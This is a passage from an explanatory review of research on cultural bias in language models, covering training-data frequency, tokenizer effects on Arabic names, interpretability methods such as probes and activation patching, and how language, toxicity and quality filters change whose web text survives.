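Most of the model's responses were what Li and colleagues call diffuse items, such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, which it produced for at least half of the cultures without a strong link to any of them. These were only 4% of the different foods and 11% of the different garments, but they made up 79% of food responses and 91% of clothing responses. Memorised items made up about 4% of food responses and under 1% of clothing responses. Nearly all the diffuse garments were at least 1,000 times as common in the corpus as the memorised ones, so the model tended to write "shirt" whichever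 culture the prompt named.

The model also attributed one culture's items to another. For example, it described Koreans wearing kimonos and Chileans eating *churrasco*, which it had memorised as Brazilian. These items tended to come from cultures with a lot of text about food or clothing. Food items tended to be attributed to cultures with little text about food, but there was no such pattern for clothing.

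Every prompt named a culture, so these results concern the knowledge gap and how readily a model uses what it knows, not the cultural default. A diffuse response also isn't necessarily a Western one. Rice and chicken belong to no particular culture, although jeans are more plausibly American. The United States is one of the most frequently mentioned cultures in the corpus, yet 96% of the clothing responses for it were diffuse. This may be because so many people now wear American clothes that few garments count as distinctively American.

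Frequent co-occurrence can also teach a model something false. In *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked models in Russian and Ukrainian where dishes from the region came from. The models too often named countries associated with the language of the question. The study traced the errors partly to pretraining text in which dishes appear alongside the wrong country. Where this is the cause, the model has learned its text correctly, and more text of the same kind would reinforce the error.

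### What a correlation can't show

Much of this evidence consists of correlations between data and models. The strongest correlation concerns political positions rather than cultural defaults. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families with public training data.

They took random samples of the training documents and had a language model judge whether each one supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. A corpus's stance on a policy is

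stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

which runs from −1 to 1. To measure the models' own stances, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, under 72 combinations of wording and instructions.

The corpora contained 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, and the models also leaned left on most issues. Across the eight policies, the average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation.

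That correlation is high, but it is based on only eight data points per model. For Falcon 2, where the correlation was also 0.88, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

A close match between a model's stances and those in its pretraining corpus also doesn't show that the corpus, let alone one website in it, produced them, because the pretraining corpora are so alike. Their stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, even though different teams assembled and filtered them. If Falcon 2 correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another one, then Falcon 2 must correlate at 0.71 or higher with the other corpus, which it never trained on.

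A correlation also doesn't measure how far the model would move if the data changed. If each of a model's stances were exactly half as strong as the corresponding stance in its data, the correlation would still be 1. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, and the model's stances may come from those documents or from subtler patterns in the other 95%, which a filter for political content would keep. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result is an association and doesn't establish that altering the data would shift the model.

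To establish that, researchers have to alter the data and train again. Some have left out whole sources. Chan and colleagues instead changed how often each country appeared. They trained very small models (163 million parameters, or adjustable weights) from scratch on ordinary text, plus a small number of artificial sentences that gave correct comparisons between countries. They repeatedly asked the models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger.

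Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country they had seen more often. They would choose France over Brazil, even though Brazil is about 15 times as large. Later they tended to pick a country by its position in the question, and only after that by its area. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference for countries seen more often became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they balanced the artificial sentences too, and the models learned the right answers sooner.

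This is better evidence that frequency causes a bias, because the researchers changed the frequencies themselves. But the models were tiny, and comparing the areas of countries is very different from choosing what a family eats. Balancing the mentions also meant choosing different documents, for example by leaving out articles about American politics and adding some about tropical fruit in Madagascar. The topics changed along with the counts, so the counts may not explain the whole effect. Anyone who deletes American documents to rebalance a corpus will also change its topics, and will have the same difficulty separating the two effects.

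Larger models seem to partly lose their reliance on frequency during training. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices at the earliest checkpoint for 15 out of 18 kinds of question, but its importance faded as training went on. Even late in training, the small models were still somewhat more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

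### When a frequent word still fails

Naous and Xu (2025) found in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* that models often have trouble with the most common Arab names and dishes. Frequency in the training data therefore can't be the only cause of the bias, because models would then handle common names and dishes better than rare ones.

Their test, CAMeL-2, has 58,086 *entities* (names of particular things, such as dishes, towns, authors and football clubs), each of which they associate with Arab, Western or other cultures. It also has 367 contexts, mostly from social media, with a gap for an entity. Both the entities and the contexts are in Arabic and English. In one task, the model reads a passage and must pick out the food it mentions, for example. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024.

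| Entity to find | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

In Arabic passages, the model was 15 points worse at finding Arab places than Western ones. In English translations of the passages, with the same places, the gap was about one point. So the model could recognise the Arab places in English, and the problem was related to Arabic.

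Naous and Xu then counted how often each entity appears in mC4, a public collection of web text. They used mC4 as a stand-in because the developers of most of these models haven't released their training data. Accuracy was highest for entities that appear between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. It was lower for many that appear fewer than ten times, which fits the frequency account. But it also fell for those that appear more than a million times, and much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

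Bias can begin with the tokenizer, which is built before the model. A typical tokenizer starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, until its vocabulary is full. Common strings of letters therefore end up as single tokens, whatever they mean. The name of the rice dish *maqluba* (Naous and Xu spell it "Makloube") also means "flipped", and Arabic writers can use it for anything upside down, so it is a good candidate for a single token. "Lasagna" in Arabic letters is a foreign word with one meaning, and is more likely to end up in several pieces.

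Then, during pretraining, every occurrence of the word adjusts the token's starting vector. If the word describes overturned things such as cars and tables 950 times and names the dish 50 times, the starting vector will mostly reflect the meaning "overturned", even in a passage about the dish.

In Naous and Xu's example, a model is given a passage that mentions the Arab dish makloube and asked to name the food. It succeeds in English, where "Makloube" can only be the dish, but fails in Arabic. When lasagna replaces makloube in the same passage, the model succeeds in both languages. Someone who looked only at the Arabic results might reasonably conclude that the model had been trained on too much text about Italian food.

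Deleting Western text would not fix this. If a developer removed every document about lasagna, Thanksgiving or the United States, the Arabic word would still mean "flipped" in 950 of 1,000 uses, because those uses come from ordinary Arabic sentences. To make the dish half of all uses, the developer would have to add 900 mentions of it or delete 900 harmless sentences about overturned objects, which would make the model's Arabic worse.

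Deletion could even do harm. The model recognised Arab entities best in English, so some English text probably helps it learn about them. A tokenizer built from a corpus with less English would also have room for more whole Arabic words, but Naous and Xu found that models did worst on place names that were a single token, especially when the token had another meaning. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies handled single-token entities best, and those with very large ones did much worse. These models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that a larger vocabulary is harmful, but it is a reason not to expect a tokenizer with more Arabic words to solve the problem.

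The same thing happens with many place names. *Matrouha*, for example, is a place, but the word also means "proposed". Among the most frequent place names in each Arab country, the largest models found barely 70% of those with another meaning, while most models found nearly 90% of the rest. They also found about 90% of Western place names in Arabic, because a foreign name spelled in Arabic letters rarely means anything else. In English, a capital letter usually distinguishes the name "Mark" from the word "mark", but Arabic has no capitals.

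Some of the competing meanings come from other languages that use the Arabic script, such as Farsi, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish. For example, Naous and Xu match the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane with the Farsi word for "weight". Models tended to do worse on Arab places and dishes whose names appeared more often, as strings of letters, in text from these languages. Adding Farsi text might help a model serve Iranians, but it could make the model slightly worse at finding Moroccan towns.

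Word senses don't explain all of the bias. In another task, Naous and Xu measured how often models gave a Western entity a higher probability than an Arab one in a sentence that called for an Arab one. The models did better in English than in Arabic on names and places, but they had trouble with food and drink in both languages. Since the ambiguity mostly disappears in English, those failures must have another cause, and frequency is an obvious candidate. Larger models also did better on ambiguous names, so the newest ones may have less trouble with them.

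The Arabic result doesn't hold consistently in other languages either. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) ran similar tests on four models from 2024 and 2025 in nine Asian languages. In most of the languages, the models were better at finding local entities than Western ones. The main exceptions were Llama and Qwen in Vietnamese and Urdu.

In most cases, the models gave the Western entity a higher probability than the local one in 30% to 40% of comparisons, even when only the local one suited the gap. Since 50% would mean no preference, they generally favoured the local entity. But the figure was only slightly higher when an entity from any culture would have suited, so the cue in the sentence made little difference. This is closer to the problem with the Arab grandmother's ravioli than to the problem of a word with two meanings.

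Tokenizers also complicate deletion because developers often reuse them. Nayeem and Rafiei found that StableLM 2, a British model, splits every American and British form in their list at the same points as GPT-4. Where the two varieties use different words, the British words took 2.64 tokens on average and the American ones 2.27. If a developer deleted American text and retrained the model with the same tokenizer, those splits would stay the same, because they depend on the text used to build the tokenizer.

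## How are cultural perspectives represented inside a model?

Two models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Suppose both name a Chinese dish when someone asks what a Korean family eats at New Year. One model may never have learned to tell the two cuisines apart, while the other may have the right information but fail to use it. These problems would need different fixes, so researchers have looked for the cause in the models' activations, mostly using linear probes, the logit lens and activation patching.

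### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. To test for nationality, they might run the model on a few hundred texts, half British and half Chinese, and save one layer's vector, h, for each text. They then look for the weights w and the constant b that make this formula as accurate as possible:

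p(British | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. If w·h + b is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it is 2, the probability is 0.88. The researchers then test the probe on texts it was not trained on, and repeat the whole procedure for every layer. With ten cultures, the probe has a set of weights for each one and picks the culture with the highest score.

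High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the information. This result needs checking, because a classifier with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples can find a pattern in almost any data. One check is to retrain the classifier on shuffled labels, which should bring the accuracy down to chance. Another is to train a classifier on only the letters or words of the text and compare its accuracy.

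Even a highly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. If you tell a model that you are Finnish and ask for the square root of 81, a probe could probably detect Finland in the activations, but the answer would be 9 whatever your nationality. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the answer changes. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

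### The logit lens

At the end of each run, a model multiplies its last vector by a large matrix, W_U, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The *logit lens* applies this last step to the vector from an earlier layer ℓ:

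p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally does just before its last step. The result shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at layer ℓ. If "lasagna" leads at layer 20 and "kabsa" has overtaken it by layer 28, something in between has changed the answer.

Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, so it can't learn the pattern itself. However, W_U was trained to decode the last layer, and earlier layers may carry the same information in a form it can't decode. If "kabsa" doesn't show up at layer 20, the model may still represent the dish there in another way. The lens also decodes only the next token, so it detects only the first piece of a name that spans several tokens.

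### Activation patching

*Activation patching* tests for a causal effect. Researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then copy activations from one run into the other. (The activations can also come from the same model at a different stage of training.)

Suppose the "clean" prompt is "For dinner, the family in Jordan cooked", and the "corrupted" prompt has Ohio in place of Jordan. The score is the logit of "mansaf", a Jordanian dish of lamb and yoghurt, minus the logit of "meatloaf". With invented numbers, and treating each dish as a single token:

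| Run | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (Jordan) | 3 | Mansaf is about 20 times as likely as meatloaf |
| Corrupted (Ohio) | −2 | Meatloaf is about 7 times as likely as mansaf |
| Restored (Ohio, with the layer-12 vector for "Ohio" replaced by the one for "Jordan") | 2 | Mansaf is about 7 times as likely as meatloaf |

The normalised effect is

effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 4/5 = 0.8

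An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Here, replacing one vector recovered 80% of the difference.

If the same replacement at layer 25 gives a score of −1.5, the effect there is only 0.1. The effect would probably be small because earlier layers had already copied information about the country into the vectors for later words, which the patch left unchanged, and not because the model no longer represented Jordan by layer 25.

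A large effect shows that replacing a vector can change the answer for one pair of prompts, but not how the layers produce that answer. Comparing Jordan with Lebanon might point to different layers than comparing Jordan with Ohio. Some results are also inevitable. Replacing the last position's vector at the last layer always gives an effect of exactly 1, because the model calculates the next token from that vector.

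### CulTrace and the order of the layers

In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tried to extract cultural information from a model's layers and express it in words. The paper's method and claims have changed considerably between versions.

In the earlier version, three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about everyday life in 14 cultures, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday within Greece. The researchers copied the activations behind each answer into a second prompt, which asked the same model for a list of related items. They then looked for items that turned up in a culture's lists more often than expected:

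distinctiveness = (observed − expected)² / expected

If "kimchi" is expected to appear 5 times in the Korean lists by chance but appears 20 times, its distinctiveness is (20 − 5)²/5 = 45. The "cultural flattening" score from China to South Korea is the sum of these values for every distinctive Chinese item that also appears more often than expected in the Korean lists.

Strong links tended to run between neighbours, such as those from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. The United States and the United Kingdom had fairly weak incoming links, partly because the score gives little weight to items that all cultures share. So this measure showed cultures blending with their neighbours, which is a different problem from Western-centric bias.

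The earlier version also claimed that models had internalised a "Western-dominance bias", but the evidence for that was weak. Some of it came from multiple-choice questions that included a wrong answer from a "high-resource" culture. Llama 3.1 chose that answer 19% of the time, compared with an average of 18% for the other wrong answers. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 20% and 16%. Worse, the high-resource cultures were Algeria, China, Iran, Mexico, Spain, the UK and the US, so an Algerian answer to a question about Greece would have counted as evidence of Western dominance.

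In the newest version, Yu and colleagues call their method CulTrace and make a different claim, about the order in which information appears. They used Llama 8B, Gemma 4B and Ministral 8B, and nearly 6,000 questions. They trained 102 decoders, one for each layer of each model. Each decoder is a language model that takes in activations and describes them in words, such as "Ethiopian cuisine".

The models read a question followed by an instruction to think about the answer. The decoders received only the activations from the instruction, because they might have answered the question themselves if given its activations too. Another language model then labelled each description by whether it mentioned the topic, the right culture or a specific answer.

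The topic tended to appear first, then the culture and then the answer. For questions about everyday life, the table gives the average layer at which the right culture first appeared.

| Culture | Gemma 4B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| China | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| Spain | 18.4 | 18.7 |
| Greece | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Ethiopia | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| Azerbaijan | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| Algeria | 25.9 | 26.2 |

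Cultures with less text in the training data seem to appear later, but Western cultures don't all come before non-Western ones. China comes before Spain and Greece in both models, which fits the earlier evidence that models contain a lot of knowledge about China. The amount of text in a country's language can't fully explain the order, because Algeria comes last even though there is far more text in Arabic than in Azerbaijani or Amharic.

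When the decoders named the wrong culture for Ministral, their most common wrong answer was "Inuit" for nine of the ten cultures, including Spain and the United States. For Gemma, "Maasai" was among the five most common wrong answers for all ten. Ministral probably doesn't treat a question about Spanish football as one about the Inuit. More likely, the decoders have default answers that they give when the activations contain little they can decode. Such defaults could also explain why "US" was the most common wrong answer for seven of the cultures with Gemma, so that result is weak evidence about Gemma itself.

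Like a probe, CulTrace therefore shows only what a decoder can recover at each layer. Its decoder is much more powerful than a probe's classifier, so it can add more information of its own. Yu and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changed the models' answers. The questions also named the country, so the results do not directly show which culture a model assumes when a question doesn't name one.

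### Gods that models recognise but don't name

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) compares what 18 open models represent internally with what they write. It covers 27 roles from mythology, such as the sun god and the goddess of love, and records who fills each role in ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. The study concerns cultural knowledge, not the cultural default or social stereotypes.

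For the probe, the models read sentences of the form "Freyja embodies the role of goddess of love", which did not mention the tradition. The probe then predicted which of the ten traditions the name came from. In the free-answer test, the models received the tradition and the role and had to supply the name. A multiple-choice test offered one name from each tradition. The table gives the percentage correct.

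| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 74 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 86 | 86 | 31 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 88 | 95 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 95 | 43 |
| Average of all 18 | 79 | 67 | 26 |

Guessing would score 10% on the probe test, and a classifier that saw only the spelling of the names scored 60%. Probes trained on the models' activations beat that classifier by about 19 points on average. A mediocre probe score is weak evidence of what a model knows. For Gemma 4 31B, the probe identified only 69% of the traditions, but the model chose the right name 95% of the time.

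In an average of 65% of cases, the probe identified the tradition but the model failed to produce the name. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent the cultures distinctly but lose the distinction when they turn activations into words. They call this "decoding suppression".

These results don't establish that the model is suppressing anything, because the probe and the free-answer test measure different abilities. The probe identifies the tradition a given name belongs to, while the free-answer test requires the model to recall a name from a given tradition. Many people could guess that Väinämöinen is Finnish without being able to name any figure from Finnish mythology, and that wouldn't mean they were suppressing the names. The multiple-choice test has the same problem, since it also shows the model the right name.

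The answer key also has errors and omissions. For "Ogres/Giants" in Greek mythology it lists only the Cyclops, so the answer "the Titans" gets no credit. For the Chinese goddess of love it lists Yue Lao, who is an old man. For the role "Thunder-god's weapon (thunderbolt, hammer, axe)", it lists Zeus as the Greek answer. These problems matter much less in a multiple-choice test, where only one option comes from the right tradition, so they probably account for some of the 41-point drop from multiple choice to free answers.

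If a dominant tradition were crowding out the right answer, the same wrong name would probably also keep coming up. But when a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. The multiple-choice test provides better evidence of crowding out, since 49% of the mistakes on Roman questions were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% if the mistakes were random. However, Greek and Roman mythology are both Western traditions, and the models did best on Japanese mythology in this test (78%) and worst on Finnish (58%).

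The study's causal evidence is weaker than it looks. Chelombitko and colleagues replaced activations from a prompt about one tradition with those from a prompt about another, and measured how often this changed which tradition's name had the higher score. Replacements typically changed this most often about 89% of the way through the layers. They conclude that culture affects the output late, but a late peak is to be expected wherever the model stores cultural information, because they replaced activations at the last position of the prompt, where the final layers determine the next token. Each model's result is also based on only about 20 pairs of prompts.

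The most convincing sign that a model has knowledge it doesn't always use comes from asking the same question in two languages. When a question counted as correct if the model answered it correctly in either English or a language associated with the tradition, the share of correct answers was about eight percentage points higher than in the better language alone. In those additional cases, the model could produce the name in one language but not the other. *Language over Content* (2025) reports a compatible finding in Gemma 2, where the paths a question takes through the model depend more on its language than on the culture it asks about.

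### A nationality in the activations but not in the text

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, used a probe on text that a model was writing. They had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to academic articles, mostly about language teaching and academic writing for engineers. Each prompt gave the model a persona, such as a British student or a Chinese postdoctoral researcher.

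At layer 18, the probe distinguished British from Chinese personas with 96.8% accuracy, and it correctly classified all 54 texts in a final test. Its accuracy with shuffled labels was 49.9%, so it wasn't just fitting noise.

The finished texts, however, showed no significant differences in grammar or tone. For example, hedges such as "perhaps" appeared in 6.6% of British sentences and 8.3% of Chinese ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The texts did differ at the positions where the probe gave its strongest scores, with hedges slightly more common in the British texts (3.4% against 2.3%). Jackson and colleagues see this as evidence that the model has learned British and Chinese styles of argument that mostly don't show in the text it writes.

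A simpler explanation is that the prompt stated the nationality. Every word the model writes can draw on the whole prompt, so the probe may have found little more than the word "Chinese" carried through the layers, like Finland in the square root example. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out.

The other control, a classifier trained on the words of the finished texts, doesn't either. It scored 37.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the set-up biased it towards wrong answers. Each topic had three British texts and three Chinese ones. When the classifier labelled a British text, the other five on that topic were two British and three Chinese, so matching texts by topic would tend to give the wrong nationality.

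Jackson and colleagues' probe was nearly perfect, but they acknowledge that a probe shows only that information is recoverable. They did not alter the activations to see whether the writing changed, and there is no evidence that the information the probe found affected the text as a whole.

### Blended together, or known and not used?

The mythology study and the earlier version of *Entangled in Representations* appear to disagree about where the fault lies. If a model represents Korean and Chinese dinners in nearly the same way, the fault is in what it has learned, and changing its last step could not separate them. If the representations are distinct and the model still names the wrong dish, the fault occurs later. Chelombitko and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in material and measurements, and accept that one model can have both faults. The newest version of Yu and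 colleagues' paper reduces the disagreement further, since it also finds that the culture becomes readable before the answer.

Cultures may look blended on some subjects but not others. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) breaks activations down into features that each respond to a recognisable idea. Related countries share features for cuisine, geography and ethnicity, but have their own for institutions and government. Such a model could confuse Korean and Chinese food while keeping the two governments apart.

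Some of the blending may also come from how it was tested. Said and Shock (*Geometric Representations of African Languages*, 2026) gave Gemma 4 31B sentences about African and Western cities, foods, landmarks and languages, translated into nine African languages and into Danish, Finnish and Quechua. For each language, they subtracted the average vector for the Western sentences from the average for the African ones to get a direction from "West" to "Africa". They compared these directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At layer 19, the average cosine was 0.75 between two African languages but 0.35 between an African language and one of the other three.

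The sentences were labeled only "Africa" or "West", so this regional pattern doesn't show that the model confuses Ghana with Kenya. In a smaller comparison with another model, Aya Expanse 32B, the pattern was statistically significant at only two of eleven layers.

The best causal evidence that models can contain knowledge of a custom without using it comes from *The Culture Within*. The paper gave models false statements about a country's customs, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the false statement just 25.5% of the time, even on questions it answered correctly when given only the country's name. *The Culture Within* then blocked the later parts of the prompt and the answer from drawing on the false statement inside the model, and the figure rose to 88.9%. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose from 17.6% to 85.7%. The false statement had therefore overridden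 the knowledge without erasing it.

The same intervention helped much less on questions that the models got wrong when given only the country's name, raising Llama's score from 7.3% to 13.9% and Gemma's from 7.0% to 25.8%, so missing knowledge is also a problem. The experiment concerns false claims in a prompt, and a Western default may not work the same way.

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 8B often identify a cultural taboo when asked about it but then fail to account for it in their responses.

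Researchers agree less about which culture models default to. *The Culture Within* used different questions for each of 75 countries and compared the activations for each question with and without the country's name. Naming the United States changed the activations least in all three models tested. This suggests that the models assume an American context when no country is named, although some of the difference between countries may come from their different questions. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more naming it tended to improve the answers (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65).

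But *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measured how often the answers to subjective questions changed when the user added "I am from" and a country. Naming the United States never changed the answers least, and it changed them most for a Qwen model and a Gemma model. This is possibly because people rarely mention being American unless it matters, so mentioning it may push a model towards exaggeratedly American answers. The two studies also used different questions and models, so neither shows what models in general assume.

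### What each explanation means for a repair

The explanations call for different repairs, and deleting Western text suits none of them very well.

| Fault | What could help | What deleting Western text might do |
|---|---|---|
| The model has little information about a culture | More text about that culture | Add nothing, and perhaps remove some of what the model knows |
| The model blends two cultures together | Text that shows how they differ | Reduce blending with Western cultures, but not between Korea and China |
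| The model has the information and doesn't use it | Better prompts, more post-training, or steering the activations | Weaken the competing Western answer, along with whatever else the text taught |

Deletion is most likely to work in the last case, but there the model already contains what it needs to answer, and changing the prompt or the finished model takes far less computing than pretraining it again. If the order CulTrace reports is right, the middle layers would be a natural place to change the finished model, because the topic has appeared by then and the answer has not. Chelombitko and colleagues recommend repairs near the output, such as looking up the answer in a database or asking in two languages. They expect more pretraining on neglected cultures to help with only a minority of the failures.

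That advice depends on suppression being the right diagnosis. If the models instead recognise names they can't recall, more text about Finnish mythology could well help, because recalling a name probably takes more exposure than recognising it. Deleting English text could then damage the models' knowledge of non-Western subjects as well as Western ones, since they scored about 18 percentage points higher on Egyptian mythology in English than in Arabic.

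## What do today's training-data filters remove, and whose text is lost?

Developers already delete most of the web text they collect, as the Olmo 3 team did, so existing filters offer some evidence of how large-scale deletion changes the mix of cultures in training data. Most of the studies below examined which documents or sentences the filters removed, but did not train models on the remaining text. Their results show whose text a model would learn from, which is only indirect evidence about its cultural default, knowledge gaps or social stereotypes.

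### Language identification

A pipeline usually begins by identifying each page's language. A small classifier uses short sequences of letters in the text to predict the most likely language, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The developer keeps the pages above some threshold. The threshold was 0.99 for C4, an English corpus that Google researchers built from Common Crawl. For FineWeb, a more recent English corpus, it was 0.65, and about 40% of pages met it.

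These classifiers can reject English from outside the main English-speaking countries. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on one page from each of 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, which often revealed where the creators were. When set to remove roughly the lowest-scoring 5% of pages, a language identifier called CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

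Some of the low-scoring pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English but contained names of people, products and places that the classifier didn't recognize as English. A Jordanian restaurant's English menu could score low for this reason, because it lists dishes such as mansaf and maqluba. Subject matter explains part of the gap, since many East Asian sites sold equipment, and product lists score low wherever they come from. But Asian pages still scored lowest after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. The study may understate the problem, because it included only pages that another language identifier had already rated as probably English.

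Smaller languages have worse problems. *CommonLID* (2026), a test on human-labeled web text in 109 languages, finds that language identification still works poorly for many of them. If a classifier has no label for a language, the pipeline discards pages in that language or files them under another. Classifiers can also mislabel pages in a large language as a smaller related one. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, report that such false matches sometimes make up more than 90% of the smaller language's data.

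### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The simplest filter for offensive text is a list of words. C4's developers deleted every page that contained any word from a list originally compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) reports that this cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. The filter removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, probably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of the deleted documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

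The word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those in White-aligned English. These are all varieties of American English, so the result concerns minorities within a Western country. The two minority varieties were scarce mainly for reasons other than the word list. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11% before the word list was applied.

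A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a text is toxic instead of checking it against a word list. Developers train it on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and the pipeline deletes any text that scores above a threshold, such as 0.8. The classifier can keep a medical page that a word list would delete, but it also learns the labellers' prejudices. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that toxicity classifiers often show racial and linguistic bias. Few languages have their own toxicity classifier. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss model, describes classifiers for eight European languages and Chinese.

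### Quality classifiers

Quality classifiers usually delete far more than either of these. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish "good" text (Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to) from a random sample of Common Crawl. It worked like a linear probe, but its input was word and phrase counts instead of a model's activations.

A high score means that a page's wording roughly resembles that of Wikipedia, books and popular links, not that the page is accurate. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and found that it gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores.

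They also ran the classifier on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Doubling local house prices, for instance, added one percentage point. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and those about Christmas and other holidays scored 6 points lower. All the writers were at American schools, so this doesn't show how the classifier treats writing from other countries. But writing about food and holidays contains a good deal of everyday cultural knowledge, and a filter that gives such writing low scores will remove some of that knowledge for every culture.

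Newer classifiers look for educational value. To build FineWeb-Edu, its developers had a large language model grade sample pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small model to imitate the grades. Pages that score below 3 are typically removed. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had another model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers they tested, 5% to 7% of pages went from failing to passing. A grandmother's blog post about kabsa could therefore fail even though an encyclopedia article with the same facts would pass.

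The filter in *CuraWeb* (2026) likewise removed a much larger share of some subjects than others. It cut a further 24.8% of documents after the basic rules had run. It removed an above-average share of pages about online communities and games, but hardly any about religion.

### How a small difference changes the mix

Suppose a developer has a million pages, 80% of them from Western countries, and uses a quality classifier to keep 10% of them. The classifier accepts 11% of the Western pages and 6% of the others.

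| | Western pages | Other pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800,000 (80%) | 200,000 (20%) | 1,000,000 |
| Share accepted | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| After filtering | 88,000 (88%) | 12,000 (12%) | 100,000 |

The general rule is

new share = old share × (group's acceptance rate / overall acceptance rate)

which here gives 20% × 6/10 = 12%. If models learn their defaults from proportions, the fall from 20% to 12% should strengthen a Western default.

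The knowledge gap depends more on the number of non-Western pages, which has fallen by 94%. Most of this loss comes from the classifier's strictness rather than its uneven treatment of the two groups. A classifier that accepted exactly 10% of each group would still have removed 180,000 of the non-Western pages and kept 20,000. Uneven treatment removed another 8,000.

The same five-point difference matters much less in a lenient filter. If the classifier accepted 91% of the Western pages and 86% of the others, the non-Western share would fall only from 20% to 19.1%. Lucy and colleagues found a gap of this size in a widely used set of rules, which removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% of those from Northern Europe. The rules remove pages that are too short or repetitive or that lack common English words. But pipelines apply several filters in turn, so small differences can accumulate.

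In that study, topic usually affected quality scores more than region did, and there was no clear link between a country's wealth and its scores.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes near-copies, either before or after the quality filters. The software splits each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and computes a set of short fingerprints from them. The chance that a given fingerprint matches between two documents equals s, the share of all their sequences that appear in both. Penedo and colleagues use 14 groups of eight fingerprints, and treat two documents as copies if all eight match in at least one group. The probability of this is

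P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

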